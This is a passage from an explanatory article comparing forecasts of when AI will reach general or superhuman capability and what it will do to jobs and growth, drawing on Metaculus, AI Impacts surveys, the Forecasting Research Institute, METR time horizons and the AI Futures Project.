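| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | Someone announces a "weakly general" AI | October 2026 | None | September 2027 |
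| Kokotajlo | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software | April 2026 | No slowdown (made explicit in August) | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | The same | April 2026 | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | Someone announces a general AI | October 2026 | None | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | Feasible, even if nobody does it | 2042 |
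| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that this has happened | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | The same | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, from the same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | Feasible, even if nobody does it | 2098 |

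None of these events would by itself end human work. The automated coder covers one occupation. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question, requires a system to pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. A system could pass these tests and still be unable to install a pump. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person, so a human translator could still be cheaper when the panel agreed that AGI existed.

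The AI Impacts events come closest to crossing the ability and cost thresholds together. But in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents had to ignore any advantage a person has just by being human, such as being acceptable on a jury. So the barber whose customers pay extra for a human could keep her job even if every event in the table happened.

Forecasters don't always give easier events earlier dates. Machines that do every task, including physical ones, for less than people charge would be a bigger achievement than AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it. But the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected them eight years earlier, and they answered in 2024, when AI was much less capable. The institute's question requires most of a panel to agree, which might take a while. Apart from that, the difference must come mainly from who answered.

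The experts' 2050 median also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Interpolating between their conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 puts that at around 2057.

### Two questions that should have the same answer

The clearest example of wording changing forecasts is AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

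If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap was about 105 years in 2022 and 56 years by the end of 2024. According to Portfolio, the researchers who run the survey still don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in the definitions and questions may contribute.

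The order of the questions probably matters. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon or a nursery teacher will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task", which brings no particular job to mind.

Some people may also read "every task" as "almost every task". In Edhan and Hellman's model, some jobs still need a person even when machines can do 99% of tasks. A researcher could expect machines to reach 99% in 2042 and think the last few jobs would take decades longer. Those jobs would employ relatively few people, so the 2042 answer may be the better guide to when most workers would face competition.

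The term AGI leaves even more room for interpretation. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The researchers could all see what the same models could do, so much of this disagreement must be over what counts as AGI.

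Even for a single question, the forecast date depends partly on how analysts process the answers. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event has a given probability of happening, and others for its probability by a given year. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 10 years and a 30% chance within 30. A lognormal curve through her two answers reaches 50% after 64 years, while a Weibull curve, another common choice, reaches it after 55.

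### How little the choice of trend explains

METR's time horizons suggest that disagreement about how fast AI is improving explains only a small part of the disagreement about dates, although people often argue about it. METR found that the horizon doubled every 89 days in data since 2024 and every 196 days in data since 2019. The table projects both trends forward from Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon in March 2026 was about 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

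| Target | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours), 50% success | 3.4 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| A month of work, 80% success | 5.8 | August 2027 | April 2029 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.0 | November 2027 | December 2029 |

This is only an illustration, because the starting value is uncertain. If it was 8 or 32 hours, the 50% dates would move by one doubling time, which is three to six months. The two trends would still give dates only one or two years apart, while the forecasts are decades apart.

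What people extrapolate makes more difference. The implied 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents on real tasks rose only from about 13 minutes to 17 in seven months. At that pace, it wouldn't reach a month of work until about 2040. That date is unreliable because it extrapolates two rough estimates over 14 years, but it is still ten years before the experts' median of 2050.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made them twice as fast, and that the gain over working without AI was doubling every five months. He thinks a company could do without human programmers when AI makes coding about 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 100% to 1,900%, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If AI currently makes programmers only 4% faster, which he treats as roughly a lower bound,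 the same calculation gives 44 months. If it makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, the result is 13 months.

The group also made forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo finds this reassuring, but the same few forecasters chose the inputs for all three forecasts, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be if different people had made them. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit they may have favoured numbers that fitted what they already believed.

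Some experts don't expect even the slower trend to continue. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. At 196 days per doubling, that horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027. The median expert expected this in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037.

But a forecaster can accept a rapid trend and still expect AGI to be decades away. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will complete most text-based work tasks with 88% to 97% success, at a quality that is just good enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation. A law firm might have AI that drafts acceptable contracts long before it has AI that beats its best partners at nearly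 everything they do.

### What happens after AI can do the coding

Forecasters disagree most about what will happen once AI can develop AI autonomously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

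The median forecast on Metaculus is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI, but the middle half of forecasts ranges from eight months to almost ten years. So two forecasters who agree on when weakly general AI will arrive can disagree by nearly a decade on when superintelligence will follow.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander separates uncertainty about when AI will be able to do most knowledge work from uncertainty about how quickly companies will adopt it. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his forecast, because nobody knows how research behaves when there is far more talent than compute. He also gives a 50% chance that, once AI has that ability, it will take less than ten years to be doing half of all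 knowledge-work jobs. Adding ten years to 2034 gives 2044, so quoting only the 2034 date makes him sound much more worried about jobs in the 2030s than he is.

Economists have a strong reason to expect growth to respond slowly to AI, since American growth has stayed near 2% a year for about 150 years. If we knew only that, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of a lasting break in the next 25 years at 25/176, or 14%. People who expect an intelligence explosion accept the record but consider it weak evidence, because people did almost all of the research in that period, and the feedback they expect begins only when machines take it over. People who expect weak links to hold growth back can accept that machines will do the research and still forecast growth not far above the historical rate.

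### Forecasts of growth and employment

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed people about the economy, including 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. In the working paper of the same name, the median respondent in each group expects US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run that official and private forecasters usually predict. The median respondents also expect only a small fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, about what an ageing population would cause anyway.

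The economists gave a 14% chance of very rapid progress by 2030, with AI that could finish years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. Even if that happened, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). In that scenario, they also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from about 62%, and the richest tenth to own 80% of wealth. AI would account for about half the fall in participation, or around ten million jobs.

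That is a remarkably small effect for AI with those abilities. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, growth reaches 15.4% by 2030 while AI does only 30% of the work. The economists in the survey would presumably reply that even very capable AI still has to wait for customers, regulators and construction.

According to Marginal Revolution, disagreement about AI's capabilities explains only 5.2% of the variance in the survey's forecasts. If forecasters' growth figures typically differ from the average by two percentage points, agreement on how capable AI will become would reduce that to about 1.95 points. Nearly all the disagreement is about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, so better capability tests would do little to bring these forecasts closer together.

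Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much larger effect on employment. Their median forecast is that 39.7% of working-age Americans would have a job five years after AGI, about a third below the 2026 level of about 59%. The middle half of the forecasts runs from 17.7% to 55.6%, and even therate at the top of that range would look like a deep recession. Their median forecast for world economic growth is 7.4% a year, far below the rates that Nordhaus and Davidson associate with a singularity. Only 28 people answered the employment question and 35 the growth question, so a few new forecasters could change either median a lot.

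### Assuming that nobody slows down

Some forecasts leave out politics. The AI Futures Project explained in August that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasters had been unclear about this before, and some had assumed it even though the group's documents implied the opposite. Sentinel, a group that forecasts global catastrophes, similarly gives a median of 2039 for superintelligence on the assumption that there are no catastrophes and no slowdown by governments or companies.

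Assuming that nobody slows down makes it easier to compare views about technology, but readers may mistake the result for a prediction of what will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2028 if nobody slows down. If she also sees a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date, her overall chance is only 30%. After the pauses of 2026, 40% doesn't seem outlandish, though most of those pauses lasted weeks rather than years.

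A conditional forecast is also hard to prove wrong. If 2028 passes without an automated coder, the forecaster can blame the pauses, and it may be impossible to tell how much they delayed progress.

### Who is asked and what they stand to gain

People who build AI expect more from it than other people do. In August 2026, Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. The staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

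The staff have a financial interest in AI succeeding. They also see new models before anyone else and do the kind of work AI does best. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. These explanations overlap so much that the poll can't separate them.

The two groups agreed more about the consequences. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. But 95% of Anthropic's staff expected the company to have more employees within a year, so they evidently don't think a company must shrink when AI does most of its work, at least while it is growing as fast as Anthropic.

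If the AI Impacts survey is biased, it is biased in the opposite direction. Only 10% of the people invited responded, and Portfolio notes that researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less at the conferences the survey drew its names from. If so, the people with the most to gain from AI, and the most direct knowledge of it, had too little influence on the 2042 date.

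Financial interest can't explain all of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the superforecasters on its panel for their accuracy on other subjects, and most of them don't sell AI. Yet their median forecasts were earlier than the AI experts' for AGI and for eight-hour software tasks.

### Who has been right so far

Long-range forecasts have often predicted advances in AI too early. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected in 1988 that a supercomputer would match the processing power of a human brain before 2010. Supercomputers reached the speed he had in mind, but nobody knew how to make one think like a person.

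*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes limited evidence that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The latest AI Impacts median fits this pattern, at 18 years away when researchers gave it, as does the Forecasting Research Institute's, at 24. But the 2016 AI Impacts median was 45 years away, at 2061, and over the next eight years it moved 19 years earlier, to 2042.

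Over shorter periods, forecasters have sometimes been too cautious. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what METR's 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median member of the public said 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos. The public's forecast for December was already too low, and the experts' forecast was only 18 minutes higher than the new figure.

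People with short timelines have done better on this kind of question. In a forecasting exercise for 2025, the participants' combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their success over one year lends that date some support, but they only had to extend a visible trend by one year. For the 2030 date to be right, the trend must also carry over to abilities that the benchmarks don't test.

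Kokotajlo and Lifland have also checked their best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario they published with others in April 2025. It is fair to judge it as a forecast because its dates were close to Kokotajlo's own median when the writing began, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026). In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The project counts the early-2026 part, about the automation of coding, as a success. But the Chinese government hadn't brought the country's AI projects together as the scenario described, security at American companies was weaker than in the scenario, and a survey showed no rise in public attention.

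The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. They also revised their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, which lowered the measured pace. Still, few people who expected normal progress in 2025 have published predictions detailed enough to grade the same way.

Many forecasters have changed direction more than once. In late 2024, Metaculus' median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026, and its median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was January 2032. By June 2026, they had moved later, to June 2028 and February 2033. Four months later, they were September 2027 and November 2030. FutureSearch (2026) describes Kokotajlo and Lifland moving their dates later during 2025, then closer again in early 2026 after rapid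 progress at Anthropic. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but if a median can move by more than two years in four months, differences of a year or two between forecasts don't mean much.

The record therefore gives more reason to trust forecasts of next year's benchmark results than forecasts of the end of work. So far, machines have mostly improved on tests faster than many people expected, but they have not replaced people as soon as the boldest forecasters predicted.

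### Acting without agreeing on a date

Economists with very different forecasts have signed the same four-sentence statement on AI. By 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel prizewinners, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The statement warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It names large-scale job losses as a risk and big gains in living standards as an opportunity.

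The statement gives no date or probability for AGI. An economist who sees a 14% chance of rapid progress and someone who is certain of it can both agree that AI "may" become radically more powerful. The signatories want leaders to steer AI towards complementing people, but they don't say which taxes or rules would do that, so they could still disagree about almost every policy that affects workers.

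Forecasters can disagree about the date and still agree on preparing early. A country that needs ten years to set up a new way of sharing the income from machines would have to begin in 2032 to be ready by 2042, and it is already late if the right date is 2030.
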